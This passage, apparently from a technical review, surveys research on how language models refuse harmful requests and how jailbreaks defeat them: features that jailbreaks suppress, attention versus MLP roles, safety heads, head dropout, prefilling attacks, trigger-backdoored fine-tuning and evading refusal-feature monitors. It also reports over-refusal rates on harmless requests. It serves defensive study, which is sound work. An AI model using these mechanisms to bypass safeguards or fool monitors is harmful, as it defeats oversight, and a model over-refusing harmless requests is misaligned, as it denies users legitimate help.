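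The evidence for real backups is better in Gemma, where the dormant features became active on a wider range of tokens. Turning them up on harmless requests made Gemma describe meditation as potentially harmful and, at higher levels, refuse to discuss it. In Llama, turning them up only produced garbled text containing the word "no".

Prakash and colleagues also looked for features that matter in combination. They fitted a factorization machine, a model that predicts whether a request is harmful from single features and from pairs:

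$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i f_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle v_i, v_j \rangle f_i f_j$$

The last term lets two features together count for more or less than the sum of their separate effects, which a linear probe can't represent. In Llama, removing only the features added at this stage overcame 330 refusals, compared with 101 for the features a linear probe weighted most heavily. The team concludes that refusal features interact non-linearly. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the team chose the added features for their similarity to ones already known to be critical, but chose the probe's features by weight alone.

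### Safety features that a jailbreak silences

A search that starts from active features can miss inactive ones that matter. About 99% of features are inactive on a given prompt, and Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, distinguish two reasons for this. The prompt may not drive a feature at all, or it may drive the feature while other active features suppress it. They propose that a jailbreak can work by suppressing a safety feature, for instance when a fictional frame activates "story" features that inhibit it.

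They used transcoders, relatives of SAEs that describe how an MLP turns its input into its output. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector $e_f$ that determines what it responds to. For a feature $f$ and a prompt $P$, they define

$$\alpha_f(P) = e_f \cdot \bar{r}(P), \qquad \gamma_f(P) = \sum_{s} |w_{s \to f}|\, \bar{a}_s(P)$$

The drive $\alpha_f$ measures how well the average residual stream $\bar{r}$ matches what the feature responds to. The suppression $\gamma_f$ adds up the activity $\bar{a}_s$ of every feature $s$ that inhibits $f$, weighted by the strength of the connection. A third quantity, $\mathrm{SC}(f)$ for safety criticality, is the share of refusals that turn into harmful answers when the researchers switch $f$ off. The counterfactual activation potential is the product

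$$\mathrm{CAP}(f) = z_\alpha(f) \cdot z_\gamma(f) \cdot \mathrm{SC}(f)$$

where $z_\alpha$ and $z_\gamma$ are the averages of the first two quantities over refused prompts, expressed as standard deviations above or below the mean for that model's validated features.

The score has two weaknesses. First, with a criticality of 0.5, a feature one standard deviation above average on both drive and suppression scores $1 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and a feature one standard deviation below average on both gets the same score because the negatives cancel. Second, $\alpha_f$ measures the drive after suppression, not the drive the feature would have received without it, because the residual stream already contains the output of the inhibiting features.

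Measuring criticality for every feature would take too long, so Swain and Dutta first selected 50 candidates per model that were more active on refused prompts than on benign ones. In five models of up to 8 billion parameters, 78 to 100% of the candidates turned at least one refusal into a harmful answer when switched off individually. One refusal is a low threshold, but switching off the strongest feature, in Gemma 3 4B, changed 82.5% of the refusals tested.

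For three chat models, they then compared refused requests with successful PAIR rewrites of the same requests. In Qwen3 8B, six of the ten features they examined became less active, while the suppression acting on them roughly doubled or tripled. The largest change was in Qwen3 1.7B, where one feature's activation fell by 80%. But the most critical feature in Gemma 3 4B became 16% more active under the attack, so a feature can matter for refusal even if a jailbreak doesn't make it less active.

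The researchers tested the proposed cause by amplifying the inhibiting features on refused prompts without changing the text. At the strongest setting, the safety features lost 42% of their activation on average, and 29% of refusals became harmful answers. Amplifying random features from the same layers changed 5%. The inhibiting features also affect other parts of the model, so some of the harmful answers may have had another cause. The reverse test also suggests this, since weakening the suppression on a jailbreak prompt, or restoring a silenced feature to its former level, rarely brought the refusal back.

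Swain and Dutta argue that ranking features by closeness to the refusal direction, as Prakash and colleagues did in the first stage of their search, misses the features that jailbreaks suppress. Of the ten features in Qwen3 8B, six lost activation. The five closest to the refusal direction included only one of these six, while the five with the highest CAP included four. Five features chosen at random would include three on average, so the low count for the older method is interesting, but CAP beat chance by only one feature.

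### Whether features make a better defence

A defence could strengthen refusal features when a request looks dangerous, or monitor them for signs of a jailbreak. Swain and Dutta cite Assogba and colleagues (2026), who select features by comparing harmful requests with jailbreak prompts, then steer those features to mitigate attacks. The case for using SAEs this way depends on whether they outperform a plain direction, which takes much less compute to find.

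The evidence here favours steering along a single direction over steering with SAE features. Joad and colleagues found the same trade-off with SAE features as with ordinary directions, and sometimes a worse one. When they turned up the features for help with crime, Llama refused 59% of the requests it should refuse and 98% of those it should answer. Yeo and colleagues treat steering along the single direction as the upper bound that feature-based methods try to approach. Prakash and colleagues cite a study by O'Brien and colleagues in which steering refusal through SAE features could degrade Phi-3 Mini's general performance.

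Yeo and colleagues report that refusal features are better for monitoring than full activations, but this depends on how they scored the test. They trained one probe on the full activation and another on the refusal features alone, then tested both on successful jailbreaks. In Llama, the full-activation probe scored 3% and the feature probe 66%. As they describe the test, a probe was correct if it labelled a jailbreak harmless, because the model had not refused it. The full-activation probe therefore labelled 97% of the jailbreaks harmful, as a monitor should, and the feature probe only 34%. The feature probe was better at showing whether the model would refuse but worse at detecting harm. The test doesn't measure how often the full-activation probe would flag harmless requests in similar disguises.

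A monitor that relies on refusal features is also vulnerable to the attacks it is meant to detect. The jailbreaks that Yeo and colleagues studied lowered these features substantially, although nobody had designed them to evade detection by an SAE. An attacker who knew which features a monitor used could probably lower them further.

Features may not be stable enough to monitor from a fixed list. Prakash and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. When Prakash and colleagues sorted Llama's critical features by the kinds of harm that activated them, the categories matched human judgements of the same features only 13% of the time. *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features* (Das, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports groups of features in Gemma 2 2B that made answers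 more harmful when amplified, but the effect was much weaker on harmless rewrites of the same prompts. A list based on known attacks could therefore miss the features that matter in a new one.

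## Which components of the network produce a refusal

The attention and MLP components of each layer write the directions and features found in a model's activations, so a developer who wants to strengthen refusal needs to know which components produce it. Three studies from 2026 seem to disagree. Siu and colleagues conclude that attention provides most of the signal that separates harmful from harmless requests. Zong and colleagues find that refusal depends mainly on the MLPs, especially in layers 8 to 11. Weng and colleagues find that attention exposes harm in early layers and MLPs write the refusal in late ones.

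Much of the disagreement comes from what each team measured.

| Study | What the researchers did | When a component counts as important |
|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | Removed the refusal direction from the outputs of individual components | Removing the direction there helps to suppress refusal |
| Zong and colleagues | Copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching base model | The copied weights make the base model refuse |
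| Weng and colleagues | Measured how each component changes the likely first words of the reply | Its output favours refusal words more on harmful requests than on harmless ones |

### Components that build the refusal direction

Siu and colleagues studied four chat models with 2 to 24 billion parameters. In each model, they found the layer, between 13 and 19, where ablating the difference-in-means direction suppressed refusal most. They then examined the 27 to 39 components that write to the residual stream before that layer. Using the step-by-step search described earlier, they discarded components as long as removing the direction from the remaining ones kept most of its effect on refusal.

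This left 10 to 13 components per model, or 28 to 48% of the upstream components. Removing the direction from these alone produced 88 to 101% as many harmful answers as removing it once from the whole residual stream. The 101% comes from Mistral Small 3.2 and partly reflects a weak baseline, since removing the direction from all 35 upstream components of that model produced harmful answers to 94% of the test prompts, compared with 86% for the ten selected components.

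The researchers call these sets sparse, but they contain more than a quarter of the upstream components, which is a lot. The sets also depend on the search. When the researchers broke ties at random, 8 to 12 components appeared in every version of a model's set, while 3 to 9 others appeared only in some. They report that attack success stayed within about five points when they varied the search thresholds, but their figures show falls of 13 to 20 points in three of the four models at one setting.

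To see which components build the direction, they measured how much each one's average output differs between harmful and harmless requests. If $r_c$ is that difference for component $c$ and $r$ is the full refusal direction, the component's share is

$$\alpha_c = \frac{r_c^\top r}{\|r\|^2}$$

In the earlier toy example, $r = (3, 4, 0)$. A component with $r_c = (2, 1, 0)$ would have a share of $(6 + 4)/25 = 0.4$, or 40% of the direction.

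Attention components made the largest individual contributions in all four models. MLP contributions were smaller and more evenly spread, but every selected set contained more MLPs than attention components. The claim that attention dominates is therefore based on its largest individual contributions, and the many smaller MLP contributions also matter in total. The selected components together accounted for only 50 to 63% of the direction.

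The MLPs generally wrote towards refusal on both harmful and harmless requests. Several attention components wrote towards it on harmful requests, but were neutral or wrote against it on harmless ones. Suppose the MLPs add 4 points of refusal to every request, attention adds 3 points to harmful requests only, and the model refuses above 6. Harmful requests then reach 7 and harmless ones reach 4. Attention accounts for the whole difference, but without the MLPs' 4 points, harmful requests would reach only 3 and the model would not refuse them. A component can therefore be necessary for refusal without helping the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

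In Qwen3-4B, two MLPs wrote against the refusal direction on average, but leaving either out of the intervention lowered attack success by about 10 percentage points. Later components respond to what earlier ones write, so a component's direct contribution can be a poor guide to its total effect.

### Weights that carry refusal into a base model

Zong and colleagues used two pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a safety-trained version of it. In the Qwen pair, the base is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the safety-trained version is RealSafe-R1-7B. In the other pair, the base is Llama-3.1-8B. Zong and colleagues copied attention weights, MLP weights, or both from a range of layers. The table shows how many of 30 harmful prompts from each of three test sets (TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, in that order) the resulting hybrid refused. The safety-trained model refused all of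 these prompts, and the base model answered them.

| Weights copied | Qwen pair | Llama pair |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 5 / 2 / 10 | 5 / 0 / 0 |
| MLP, all layers | 19 / 17 / 27 | 21 / 4 / 17 |
| Both kinds, first half of the layers | 8 / 11 / 10 | 18 / 2 / 10 |
| Both kinds, second half of the layers | 9 / 11 / 18 | 0 / 2 / 0 |

In every comparison, the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights. The difference grew in a follow-up test on the Qwen pair with 100 harmful prompts, where the MLP hybrid refused 61 and the attention hybrid refused 8.

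Part of the gap may come from the number of weights copied, since the MLPs hold about four times as many weights as the attention components in the Llama model and about seven times as many in the Qwen model. The experiment therefore shows that the MLPs as a whole carry more of the transferable refusal, but not that they carry more per weight.

In the Qwen pair, transferring the MLPs also transferred some over-refusal. Of 100 harmless prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its base answered, the MLP hybrid refused 33 and the attention hybrid refused 2. Useful and mistaken refusals therefore seem to depend on much the same weights in this pair. In the Llama pair, the MLP hybrid refused none of the harmless TwinPrompt requests, but there were only five.

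The researchers next divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and searched for the best combination by starting from the base model and repeatedly adding whichever block increased refusal most. The block covering layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, which spanned two model families and three test sets, but it won four of them by only a single refusal. In the other two, it tied with other blocks (in one, no block produced any refusals), and the researchers broke the ties by counting safe answers that weren't explicit refusals.

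The models chose their words partly at random, so with margins this small, chance could have changed the order. The larger follow-up test provides somewhat better evidence. Among the seven blocks in the Qwen pair, layers 8 to 11 again came first with 13 refusals out of 100, but layers 20 to 23 were close behind with 11. The team did not run it on the Llama pair.

The effects of different blocks are also not additive. In five of the six searches, adding another safety-trained block at some point reduced refusal. For the Qwen pair on TwinPrompt, six blocks produced 24 refusals and all seven produced 19. A block's effect can depend heavily on which other blocks have already been copied. Layers 20 to 23 of the Llama model produced no refusals on any test set when copied alone, but they raised refusals from 12 to 21 when added last on TwinPrompt and cut them from 8 to 4 when added to six other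 blocks on SGXSTest.

The same problem appeared within the block that came first. In the Qwen pair, copying the MLPs of layers 8 and 9 together produced fewer refusals than copying layer 8's alone on all three test sets. A ranking from this method therefore measures how useful a set of weights is inside a particular hybrid, which may differ from its contribution in the complete safety-trained model.

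### Components that make refusal words more likely

Weng and colleagues measured what each component does to the model's choice of words. They took the activation $h$ at a point inside the network and converted it into token scores as if the network ended there. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be a set of tokens associated with refusal and $\mathcal{C}$ a set associated with compliance, and let $z_t(h)$ be the score of token $t$. The refusal evidence score is

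$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

This is the logarithm of the ratio between the total probabilities of the two sets. A positive score means that the refusal tokens are more likely. The refusal writing score is the change that one component makes:

$$\mathrm{RWS} = \mathrm{RES}(h_{\text{after}}) - \mathrm{RES}(h_{\text{before}})$$

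A component could score highly by favouring "I can't" on every request. To measure the response to harm specifically, the researchers averaged the writing score over harmful requests and subtracted its average over harmless ones:

$$\Delta\mathrm{RWS} = \overline{\mathrm{RWS}}_{\text{harmful}} - \overline{\mathrm{RWS}}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Suppose an MLP raises the evidence score from −1 to 3 on harmful requests and from −3 to −2 on harmless ones. Its writing scores are 4 and 1, so the difference is 3.

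A separate test of recognition used a linear probe trained to detect harm from each component's output, in all 18 of the study's pairs of base and post-trained models. On average across layers, harm was easier to detect from attention outputs than from MLP outputs in all 36 models, and the gap was largest in early layers. Adding the early attention outputs to the residual stream made harmful and harmless requests easier to separate there. Adding the MLP outputs made almost no difference, probably because the stream already contained the same information.

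The writing scores gave the opposite ranking. Summed over all layers, the MLPs did more harm-specific writing than attention in every post-trained model. Post-training strengthened the MLPs' writing in all 18 pairs, but attention's in only 12. Some layers wrote against refusal, and for the MLPs this opposing contribution fell from 78% of the positive contribution to 32% after post-training. Probes did not become systematically better at detecting harm, so post-training seems mainly to change how the model uses a distinction the base model already makes.

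The evidence score depends on the words chosen to represent refusal, so the researchers repeated the comparison in three chat models with three other word lists, including two drawn from the models' own replies. Counting the original list, the MLPs wrote more towards refusal than attention did in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and list. Post-training also increased the MLPs' writing towards refusal much more than their writing towards control lists of other words.

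### Whether attention acts through the MLPs

If attention recognises harm and MLPs turn that recognition into refusal, then blocking the MLPs should stop a change in attention from affecting the reply. Weng and colleagues tested this by patching the outputs of selected attention layers on 100 harmless requests, replacing them with outputs from matching harmful requests, and counting refusals. They then repeated this while holding selected later MLPs at their original values from the harmless requests.

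The result was clearest in Gemma 4 12B, which refused 14 of the harmless requests normally, 58 after the attention swap, and 16 after the same swap when the later MLPs kept their original outputs. In Qwen3-8B, the corresponding counts were 11, 39 and 14. Much of attention's effect on refusal therefore passed through later MLPs in these two models.

The researchers also compared restoring MLP outputs with restoring attention outputs at the same depth, because restoring almost any downstream component might undo an earlier change. On separate requests in three models, restoring the MLP outputs removed 27 to 83% of the shift in the refusal evidence score. Restoring the attention outputs removed 19% in one model and made the shift larger in the other two. This is good evidence that the MLPs have a particular role in the shift.

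The choice of MLP layers mattered less in some models than in others. In Gemma, restoring a random set of later MLPs removed 73 to 84% of the shift, almost as much as the 82 to 87% for the selected set. In Qwen3-8B, the random set removed only about 30%, less than half as much as the selected set. The experiment gave weak results in Qwen3.5-9B, where the attention swap left refusals of harmless requests at 29 and restoring the MLPs removed only 11 to 19% of the shift in the score. The path from attention to MLPs may matter less in that model, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong layers.

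### How all three results can be true

A simple example shows how the studies can reach different conclusions about the same network. Suppose attention adds 3 units of a harm signal to harmful requests and none to harmless ones, before and after safety training. The base model's MLPs turn each unit into 0.2 points of refusal, and the safety-trained model's MLPs turn it into 2. A harmful request then produces 0.6 points of refusal in the base model and 6 in the safety-trained model.

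Copying the safety-trained model's attention weights into this base model would not change the score, because the base model's attention already provides the signal. Copying the MLP weights would raise the score from 0.6 to 6. A researcher who compared only the safety-trained model's activations on harmful and harmless requests would trace the difference to attention, but one who looked at the words each component favours would attribute refusal mostly to the MLPs.

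Weng and colleagues found that base models already contain a readable harm signal, which is evidence for the main assumption in this example. Their patching experiment also connects attention with later MLPs. Much of the remaining difference between their results and those of Siu and colleagues is explained by which layers were measured. Siu and colleagues examined only components before layers 13 to 19, so they could not have detected an MLP near the output that turns the refusal direction into words.

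Real networks are less tidy than the example. Copying attention weights restored some refusals in the Qwen pair, including 10 out of 30 on AdvBench, so safety training had also changed something useful in attention. A probe's success on a base model doesn't show that the model's later layers can use the signal, and none of the three experiments applies all the methods to one pair of models. The division between recognising harm and writing refusal fits the results well, but the relative importance of attention and MLPs may differ between models.

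### Middle layers or late layers

The studies' findings conflict more seriously on depth. Layers 8 to 11 are roughly 25 to 40% of the way through the models that Zong and colleagues used. Weng and colleagues found that the final quarter of the network accounted for a median of 64% of the MLPs' positive contributions to refusal in post-trained models, compared with 23% in base models.

The evidence score may favour late layers because it applies the model's final conversion into words to activations from every depth. Suppose a middle MLP writes a signal that has no direct effect on any word, and a late MLP converts that signal into a preference for "I". The score attributes the preference entirely to the late MLP. A weight transplant could instead attribute it to the middle MLP, because changing that MLP's output also changes everything downstream.

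The comparison between base and post-trained models also varied the input format, since the base models read plain requests and the post-trained ones read requests inside a chat template. Weng and colleagues repeated the test on six pairs, giving both models in each pair identical plain text. Post-training still increased the MLPs' total refusal writing in all six pairs, but the share from the final quarter of layers rose in only two. In Llama-3.1-8B, that share fell from 25% to 23%, and the layer with the strongest writing was closer to the middle. The shift to late layers is therefore partly due to the chat format, or to how post-trained models respond to it.

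These points reduce the discrepancy but don't explain why copying the second half of the layers restored more refusals than copying the first half in the Qwen pair, yet restored almost none in the Llama pair. The late Llama layers may need a signal that only the safety-trained early layers provide. Measuring the writing scores inside the hybrids would test this by showing whether copied middle MLPs cause the base model's own late MLPs to write refusal. Without such a test, a developer has more reason to treat MLPs as important than to protect layers 8 to 11 in particular.

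### Earlier reports of safety heads and neurons

Earlier studies also linked safety to a small part of the network. In 2024, Wei Zhao and colleagues used layer-wise pruning, which removes layers to see what depends on them, to identify what they called safety layers. According to Zong and colleagues, Boyi Wei and colleagues located safety-critical regions in about 3% of a model's parameters that same year. Boyi Wei's group identified neurons, the individual units inside a component, that mattered for safety but not for general ability. The group also found that safety and general ability were easier to separate in MLPs than in attention.

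This is compatible with the much larger share of components found by Siu and colleagues, because percentages of weights, neurons, heads and whole components can't be compared directly. If 3% of the weights are scattered over every layer, for example, they involve all the model's components.

Other researchers looked for individual attention heads that matter for safety. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, scored each head by how strongly its output $o_h$ at the last token aligns with the refusal direction $r$:

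$$s_h = \frac{|o_h^\top r|}{\|r\|}$$

They then switched off the highest-scoring heads for each of 50 harmful requests. In four chat models with 784 to 1,024 heads each, switching off a moderate number produced many more harmful answers. For example, with 50 heads off, Llama 3 8B answered a harmful request it normally refused. Many of the same heads ranked highly across different requests, and these were mostly in the middle and later layers.

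The fifty heads make up about 5% of the total in Llama 3, but the evidence that they specialise in safety is incomplete. The researchers report no comparison test that switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads. Their score also doesn't distinguish heads that write towards refusal from heads that write against it, so it can select heads that oppose refusal. Removing many heads also damages the model more generally. With 200 heads off, Qwen 7B answered 46% of the requests by saying that it wasn't sure what the user meant. Such replies look safe to a classifier but don't show that refusal still works.

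Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these locations also differ from those found by Zhou and colleagues, whose safety-critical heads were mainly in early layers. The scoring method may explain the difference, because it finds heads that write directly along the refusal direction, whereas an early head could matter by passing information about harm to later components. Early heads would then help the model recognize harm, and later heads would help build the refusal direction, but no test here confirms this.

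### Spreading refusal over more heads

Huang and colleagues also found that jailbreaks weaken the heads they had identified. Several kinds of jailbreak lowered the total score of the top eight heads compared with plain harmful requests, although they did not all affect the same heads. One attack on Llama 2 almost silenced one important head while strengthening another. The weakening resembles the loss of attention to harmful words that Arditi and colleagues saw with an adversarial suffix.

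The team reasoned that a model would be harder to attack if its refusals depended on more heads. In August 2025, they proposed attention head dropout, which switches off random heads while training the model to refuse. At each training step, the method makes a random choice for every head in every layer:

$$o_h' = \frac{M_h}{1 - \beta}\, o_h, \qquad M_h = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{with probability } 1 - \beta \\ 0 & \text{with probability } \beta \end{cases}$$

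Here $\beta$ is the dropout rate. The method scales up the outputs of the remaining heads to keep the average size of the signal the same. After training, all the heads stay on and the scaling stops.

Suppose a refusal needs 8 points of signal and a single head supplies them all. At a dropout rate of 0.5, that head is off half the time, so the model often fails to refuse during training and the loss is high. If four heads each supply 2 points, the model loses the whole signal only when all four are off, which happens one time in 16. When two are on, dropout's scaling doubles each one's contribution to 4 points, which restores the full 8. Training therefore favours weights that spread the signal across several heads.

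The researchers applied this to models that already refused. They collected each model's own replies to 256 harmful instructions, $D_H$, and to a set of ordinary instructions, $D_B$, and trained the model to reproduce both. The loss is

$$L = \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{D_H}\big[-\log \pi_{\beta_1}(y \mid x)\big] + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{D_B}\big[-\log \pi_{\beta_2}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\beta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives reply $y$ to request $x$ at dropout rate $\beta$. They set $\beta_1$ to 0.5 for harmful instructions and $\beta_2$ to 0 for ordinary ones, so only the training on refusals involved missing heads. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, ordinary replies received most of the weight, which helps to preserve the model's other abilities.

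The researchers then ran four attacks. Two are versions of AutoDAN, GA and HGA, which rewrite prompts with a genetic algorithm. SI-GCG searches for adversarial suffixes, and the adaptive attack uses the model's token probabilities to guide a random search. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies before and after training, rounded to whole numbers.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B | Qwen2 7B |
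|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-GA | 38 → 1 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1 |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 71 → 0 | 100 → 1 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 21 |
| SI-GCG | 80 → 0 | 74 → 0 | 81 → 0 | 75 → 8 |
| Adaptive attack | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 4 |

Nearly all the attacks failed afterwards, but AutoDAN-HGA still succeeded about a fifth of the time on Qwen2. When the researchers again switched off the highest-scoring heads, harmful answers increased much more slowly than before.

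The measured side effects were small. Llama 3's score on MMLU fell from 65.0% to 63.8%, and the largest drop on any test was 2.5 points, for Llama 2 on a set of science questions. Some other scores rose slightly. On a difficult set of harmless requests, over-refusal rose from 79% to 81% in Llama 2 and stayed level or fell slightly in the other three models. Lower dropout rates could cause overfitting and a noticeable loss of ability.

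The main weakness is that Huang and colleagues compared their trained models only with the originals. Ten passes over 256 refusals might improve robustness even without dropout, and they did not test this. We have some reason to expect dropout to matter, because the models were learning to reproduce their own replies and would have had little to correct without it. Still, the results don't separate the effect of dropout from that of the extra training.

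It is also unclear whether more heads carry refusal after training. The work on MLPs suggests that training may instead teach later MLPs to produce a refusal from a weaker attention signal. Switching off the main heads would then weaken refusal less, even if those heads still carried most of the signal. Researchers could test these two explanations by copying only the trained attention weights or only the trained MLP weights into the original model and seeing which hybrid keeps more of its refusals when the main heads are switched off.

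## Why refusal is decided at the start of the answer

Refusal depends on certain positions in the answer as well as on certain components of the network. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's reply. Further into the reply, the model behaves much like the base model it came from. They call this shallow safety alignment, and a model trained this way is safe only as long as its answer opens with a refusal.

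### How far into the answer safety training reaches

Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models. They took 330 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fed these answers to both versions one token at a time. At each position $k$, they measured how much the two versions disagreed about the next token, using the KL divergence:

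$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the base model would open with "Sure" 90% of the time and "I" 10% of the time, and the chat model does the reverse. The divergence at the first token is $0.9 \ln 9 - 0.1 \ln 9 \approx 1.76$. If both models continue identically after "Sure", the divergence is 0 at every later token, even though the chat model rarely opens that way.

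In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Further training raised the divergence at later tokens in Llama 2, so the low later values reflect how developers had trained these models, rather than how easy it is to predict the next word in the middle of a harmful answer.

Another experiment shows why such a small change can make a model look safe. Llama 2's chat version began its replies to 96.1% of the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues started the base models' replies with one of five short openings like these and let the models continue. Without a refusal opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. With one, the rates fell to between 2.1 and 16.4% for Llama and between 1.0 and 14.1% for Gemma. Base models learn from ordinary writing that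 people who begin with "I cannot" seldom go on to comply. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making such openings more likely.

Common training methods give a model little reason to learn to refuse anywhere but at the start of an answer. People who write example replies for fine-tuning don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded or penalized for its own replies. Once these nearly always open with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful beginnings that would earn a penalty.

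### Why an answer that begins with compliance continues

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can bring this product close to zero by lowering only the first factor, the probability of the opening token. The second factor, the probability of the rest given that opening, may stay close to 1. If the answer starts with that token anyway, the model continues as the base model would.

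Some systems let a user write the beginning of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. When Qi and colleagues started Llama 2's replies with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time. Adversarial suffixes often have a similar effect, because attackers usually find them by searching for text that makes an agreeable opening more likely. Repeated sampling gives the model more chances to open without a refusal. If a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts opens differently is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

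There is some evidence of the same momentum in a commercial model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the internal mechanisms of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku through a series of case studies. *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a third-party digest, summarises the two that concern refusal. In the refusal study, a general signal for harmful requests combines features for specific kinds of harm that the model learned in pretraining. This is consistent with the finding by Weng and colleagues that base models already carry a readable harm signal. In the jailbreak study, features that keep the text grammatical compete with the safety mechanisms, and the model finishes its grammatical structure before it can refuse. This suggests that some of the momentum arises because a refusal in the middle of a sentence is bad grammar. These case studies cover particular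 prompts in one model, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Training on answers that recover

The first remedy Qi and colleagues tried was to train on the replies that people never write, in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. Each example consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model sees the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to continue with the refusal. The loss is

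$$L = \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(y' \mid x')\big]$$

where the second term trains the model to keep its original replies $y'$ to ordinary instructions $x'$. In half of the cases $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it is anywhere from 1 to 100. They applied this to Llama 2's chat version with 256 harmful examples and an $\alpha$ of 0.2. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

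| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful start of 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Harmful start of 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Adversarial suffix, on two test sets | 36.5 and 65.6 | 18.4 and 19.0 |
| Varied sampling, on two test sets | 54.9 and 84.3 | 11.3 and 1.0 |

The model lost little general quality. A judge preferred its answers to those of an older reference model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before. The improvement was smallest against adversarial suffixes, which still succeeded nearly a fifth of the time. Deliberately harmful fine-tuning could still undo the model's refusals.

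The harmful starts in this test were at most 40 tokens long, well inside the range of 1 to 100 that the model had trained on. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested longer ones on a version of Gemma 2 9B with the same kind of recovery training. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, this model refused 47 to 61% of the time, depending on the test set. The unmodified model refused at most 1.3% of the time, so the training partly carried over to longer starts. But only 50 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions cut refusals after a 100-token start from about 90% to 10%.

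### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

If refusal depends on the opening, fine-tuning that changes the opening should be enough to remove it. Qi and colleagues watched this happen in Llama 2. When they fine-tuned it on harmful examples, the attack success rate went from 1.5% to 87.9% within six updates, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. They therefore designed a training loss that resists change at those positions. It multiplies the usual gradient for each training token $y_t$ by a weight:

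$$w_t = 2\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t), \qquad \Delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the original chat model and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. They start out identical, so $\Delta_t$ is 0 and the weight is 1. As training makes a token more likely than it was originally, $\Delta_t$ becomes negative and the weight falls, which slows further change. A larger constant $\beta_t$ makes the weight fall faster. Suppose training has made a token about 2.7 times as likely, so that $\Delta_t = -1$. With $\beta_t = 2$, which the researchers used for the second to fifth tokens, the weight is 0.24. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, which they used after the fifth, it is 0.95, so the model can still learn the rest of the answer almost freely.

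The next table compares attack success rates, in per cent, after ordinary and constrained fine-tuning. Both chat models started below 2%.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B, ordinary → constrained | Gemma 7B, ordinary → constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 → 4.6 | 81.6 → 1.9 |
| Examples that teach absolute obedience | 79.5 → 8.1 | 83.6 → 9.1 |
| Harmful answers tied to a hidden trigger, trigger present | 90.9 → 10.9 | 82.3 → 1.9 |
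| Harmless dialogue summaries | 23.4 → 3.2 | 2.0 → 2.4 |

The models learned harmless tasks about as well with the constraint as without it. The one clear exception was Llama 2, which scored 37.4% on school mathematics with the constraint and 41.7% without it.

Protecting the opening tokens blocked most of the damage from the fine-tuning attacks, which is good evidence that the attacks worked largely through those tokens. The constraint suits companies that fine-tune models for customers and can choose the loss, but someone who has downloaded the weights will use the ordinary loss instead. It also leaves the later tokens free to change, so it is unlikely to help against a user who supplies the opening of the answer.

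### Asking for the decision again in mid-answer

Zhang and colleagues tried to recreate the start of an answer at later points without changing the model's weights. Their method uses the assistant header, the template tokens just before a reply, which are part of the post-instruction tokens. Safety training teaches the model to begin its refusals right after this header. If the software inserts the header again in the middle of a harmful answer, the model is again at the point where it learned to refuse, now with part of the harmful answer in its context.

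In the version called rethinking, the software pauses the answer at intervals, for example every 100 tokens. It copies the conversation so far, adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the answer and shows the refusal instead. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the answer. The other version runs the model on the inserted header and applies a linear probe to the activations there, without generating any text.

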